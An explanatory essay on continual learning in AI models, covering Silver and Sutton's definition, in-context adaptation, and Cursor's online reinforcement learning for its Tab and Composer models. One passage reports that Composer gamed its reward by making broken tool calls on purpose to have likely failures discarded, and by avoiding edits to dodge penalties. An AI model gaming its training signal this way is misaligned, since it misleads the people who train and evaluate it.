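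Their experiment is better evidence for a different part of Sutton's case. Agents had to sustain interactivity while observing only their own actions. Deep networks with the nonlinear units common in modern AI soon failed, while purely linear networks kept going and did better with more layers. This suggests that ordinary deep networks are bad at continuing to learn, at least on this artificial task. It doesn't show how much a released model loses by not continuing to learn.

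### Adapting without changing the weights

Silver and Sutton's definition of learning does not require changing the weights. They write in their footnote that adaptation "may happen by any means", so an agent that reads an error message and fixes its program counts as learning.

Outcome-based reinforcement learning can train a model to do this. In a task with several steps, the model chooses its action $a_t$ with probability

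$$\pi_\theta(a_t\mid q,a_1,x_1,\dots,a_{t-1},x_{t-1})$$

where $q$ is the task and $x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}$ are the results of its earlier actions. Because the results are part of the input, training strengthens useful ways of responding to them, as it did with the pages that Search-R1 retrieved. After training, $\theta$ no longer changes, but the probabilities still do, because each new result changes what the model is responding to.

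Suppose every software project uses one of eight build commands, and nothing in the task indicates which. The model can try up to eight times, and sees an error message whenever it picks the wrong one. If it ignores the errors and guesses at random each time, it finds the right command in 66% of tasks. If it never repeats a command that failed, it always finds the right one, after 4.5 tries on average. A pass-or-fail reward therefore favours attempts that use the errors. By the end of training, the weights contain a method for finding the command, which the model uses in each task to get the command itself into the context.

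This works only if the training tasks vary. If every task used the same command, the reward would teach the model that command rather than how to look for one. The big world argument is right that training cannot supply the particular facts, but training can teach a model how to find them. How well the model does this in an unfamiliar setting depends on how varied its training tasks were, which people currently decide.

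Javed told Sequoia Capital that new context changes a model's state, but that the model learned how to respond to such changes during training. On this view, a model that adapts in context is only applying what it learned earlier. But the same could be said of any learner with a fixed learning rule. In the formal definition of an agent that Lewandowski and colleagues use, a fixed rule updates the agent's internal state with each input. They compare this state to a network's weights, but text in a context window also fits the definition. Counting changes to the weights as learning, but not changes to the context, requires a further reason.

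### How much a context can do

Evidence from 2025 shows that adapting in context works for finding facts. Jin and colleagues' search agents answered test questions with fixed weights, using pages they had just retrieved to find answers they might not have known. OpenAI's o3 completed half of the METR tasks that take people an hour and a half, which would be hard to do without reading error messages and changing course. But these results measure only success, so they don't show how much of it came from adapting.

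There is also evidence that context mostly draws on what the weights already contain. In experiments by Shao and colleagues, the sentence about Python raised a Qwen model's mathematics score but lowered a Llama model's, because Llama had not learned to work that way. The sentence was a fixed instruction, not feedback, but the result suggests that a model cannot acquire every skill by reading about it.

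Sutton says a language model gets all its concepts from the training of its weights, and he wants that training to continue instead of happening once. Javed gives the example of people who lose proprioception, the sense of where their limbs are, after relying on it for 20 years. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they can learn to walk again by watching their feet. A robot could learn from a note in its context window that its sensors had failed, but it is much less clear that it could learn a new way of walking from one.

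Storage space is probably a smaller problem. The longest context windows that several companies offer hold a million tokens, or up to about two megabytes of information. That is three times the maximum that R1-Zero's pass-or-fail rewards could have supplied in its entire training. At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, a person hears and reads about 21,000 tokens in an eight-hour working day, so the window would hold about two months of it. But agents also fill the window with what they write as they work. Ord guesses that o3 wrote about a million tokens on one of those hour-and-a-half tasks, so an agent that writes that much has to discard most of it or run out of room within a day.

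When the context ends, the model loses whatever it found out. Suppose the agent in the earlier example does 100 tasks on the same project, starting each with an empty context. It has to find the build command every time, which takes about 450 tries in all. If it remembered the command after the first task, it would need about 104. Many assistants now save notes between conversations, and a note would solve this problem because a build command is easy to write down. A programmer's sense of which parts of a project tend to break is harder to write down.

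Ordinary training also doesn't reward a model for writing good notes. Silver and Sutton point out that current systems aim only at the result of the present episode. If the reward for each task depends on that task alone, a note that helps with the next one doesn't increase the reward. Trainers could let the model keep a file through 100 tasks and reward it for the total, but the reward would then provide even less information per token, and it would be harder to tell which note had helped. Patel conjectures that if information could flow from one context window to the next, models could learn to use it as flexibly as they now use a single window. His reason is that models learned to adapt within a window without being directly trained to do so.

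### Retraining on what users do

Some companies change a released model's weights based on what happens when people use it. The best-documented case is Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing a key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) explains how the company trains this model on whether people accept its suggestions.

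The difficulty is that a model can't always know what a programmer will do next, so it also has to learn when to show nothing. In Jain's simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion has probability $p$ of being accepted, its expected reward is

$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

Under the simplified reward, a suggestion is worth showing only if the chance that the user accepts it is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's length and whether it leads to further ones. Cursor trains Tab with the policy gradient, which needs attempts from the current version of the model, so it has to release each new version to users before it can take the next step. One cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, or at least 25 million per cycle.

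Jain reports that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions barely changed ($0.79\times1.28=1.01$). If users had accepted 25 out of every 100 suggestions before, they would now see 79, accept 25 and reject 54 instead of 75. On these figures, the model mainly learned when not to make a suggestion. This is still a lesson about how people respond, and the company had no stored answers to teach it from.

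Cursor has since applied the method to Composer, a model that reads files, runs commands and edits code. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say that coding models train mainly in simulated environments and that the user is the hardest part to simulate. This is close to Sutton's complaint that a simulator cannot show what investors are thinking. To address this, the Cursor team collects billions of tokens from real sessions, turns users' responses into rewards, updates all the weights, tests the result and releases it. The process takes about five hours.

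Jackson and colleagues compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users. The share of the model's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and the company was reporting on its own product. The post doesn't include the number of users or training cycles, so outsiders can't tell whether the model would keep improving for months.

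Composer's reward fits Silver and Sutton's idea of a grounded reward quite well, since it partly depends on what happened to the code. Tab's reward is a less clear fit because a programmer accepts a suggestion within seconds of reading it, usually before running it, a little like the pastry chef who approves a recipe without tasting the cake. But the programmer is also the customer, and Silver and Sutton include "likes" in their list of grounded signals, so they would probably count both rewards as grounded.

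Composer also learned things that Cursor did not want. The training software originally discarded any example in which the model had called a tool incorrectly. Composer learned to make a broken call on purpose when it was likely to fail a task, to avoid the penalty. It also began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues noticed that it was making fewer edits and changed the reward. They argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real use than in simulation, because real users complain, and each case works like a bug report.

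These cases show the model learning from the consequences of its actions, but also how much the process depends on people. Someone had to read the bug reports, and employees decide which tests a new version must pass before release. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that people keep a language model's knowledge correct by checking it and then freezing it, whereas a mind has to keep its own knowledge correct as it changes. Cursor has shortened the time between checks from months to hours, but it still needs the checks.

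### What each side would accept

Javed calls Tab and Composer "two examples of continual learning", which is a considerable concession, since both are language models that learn by reinforcement. He objects that they pool everyone's feedback. He wants to teach his own copy of a model something specific without having to "fight with 100,000 other people" over what it learns. If he made 1,000 requests in a two-hour Tab cycle, they would be about one in every 33,000 requests, so the model would mostly not learn what he was trying to teach it.

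Cursor has good reasons to pool data from many users. Jackson and colleagues say that the signal from users is noisy, so training makes progress only with large batches. Javed's reason is that updating a whole network on one example damages what it had already learned, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Companies avoid this by averaging over many users, but most learners have only one stream of experience. The Cursor team says it is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which would be closer to what Javed wants.

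The table applies three standards to the cases in this debate, one per column: the definition in Silver and Sutton's footnote, Sutton's complaint about frozen weights, and Javed's demand.

| Case | Adapts to feedback from its environment | Weights change after release | Keeps what it learns about one user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model rereading its own reasoning | No | No | No |
| Agent responding to error messages | Yes | No | Until the context ends |
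| The same agent with saved notes | Yes | No | If it can be written down |
| AlphaProof practising on variations of a contest problem | Yes | Yes | No, it drops the changes after each problem |
| Cursor's Tab and Composer | Yes | Yes | No, they pool all users |
| The agent Oak Lab hopes to build | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Hübotter and colleagues also used self-distillation to change a model's weights during a single task, as AlphaProof does, on programming problems that the model almost never solved. Both systems learned from a checker's response to their own work, and both did so to solve a single problem. If a person studied for an exam and then forgot everything, we would probably still say that they had learned.

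Silver and Sutton's paper therefore uses a looser standard for learning than Sutton does in interviews. But Silver and Sutton also want agents to have a stream of experience lasting months or years, so an agent that adapts in context would count as learning and still fall short of what they want. Sutton goes further in the abstract of *The Oak Architecture*, a 2025 conference talk, where he proposes an agent in which every component learns continually, including its model of the world, and each weight has its own adjustable learning speed. Cursor's posts describe training only the policy.

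Sutton doesn't object to copying, though, which makes pooling users' reactions look less like a defect. He told Patel that one digital agent could learn something once and pass it on to others, which he considers more important than learning from people. He would also want copies to share what they learn, but worries that outside knowledge could change or even destroy an agent that absorbs it. A company that pools all its users' reactions already shares experience in a crude way, but loses the particulars of each user.

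Patel cares less about where a model stores what it learns. He suggests that a model could call fine-tuning as a tool when a problem doesn't fit in its context, and reinforcement learning would reward it for choosing well what to teach itself. He agrees with Sutton that models trained on verifiable rewards do not yet learn from their surroundings nearly fast enough. He has also heard from researchers that the simplest approach, fine-tuning a model on everything it observes, doesn't work very well, which fits what Javed says about forgetting.

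Patel and Javed disagree about whether today's models can be the starting point. Javed told Sequoia Capital that he would not expect to take an existing model and begin updating it with Oak Lab's algorithms, because the network has to learn how to learn while it is acquiring its knowledge. He would train a new foundation model with them from the beginning. This rules out Patel's idea of starting from an existing model, but not the pretraining Patel was defending. Javed has no objection to any amount of pretraining, provided that the learning continues afterward.
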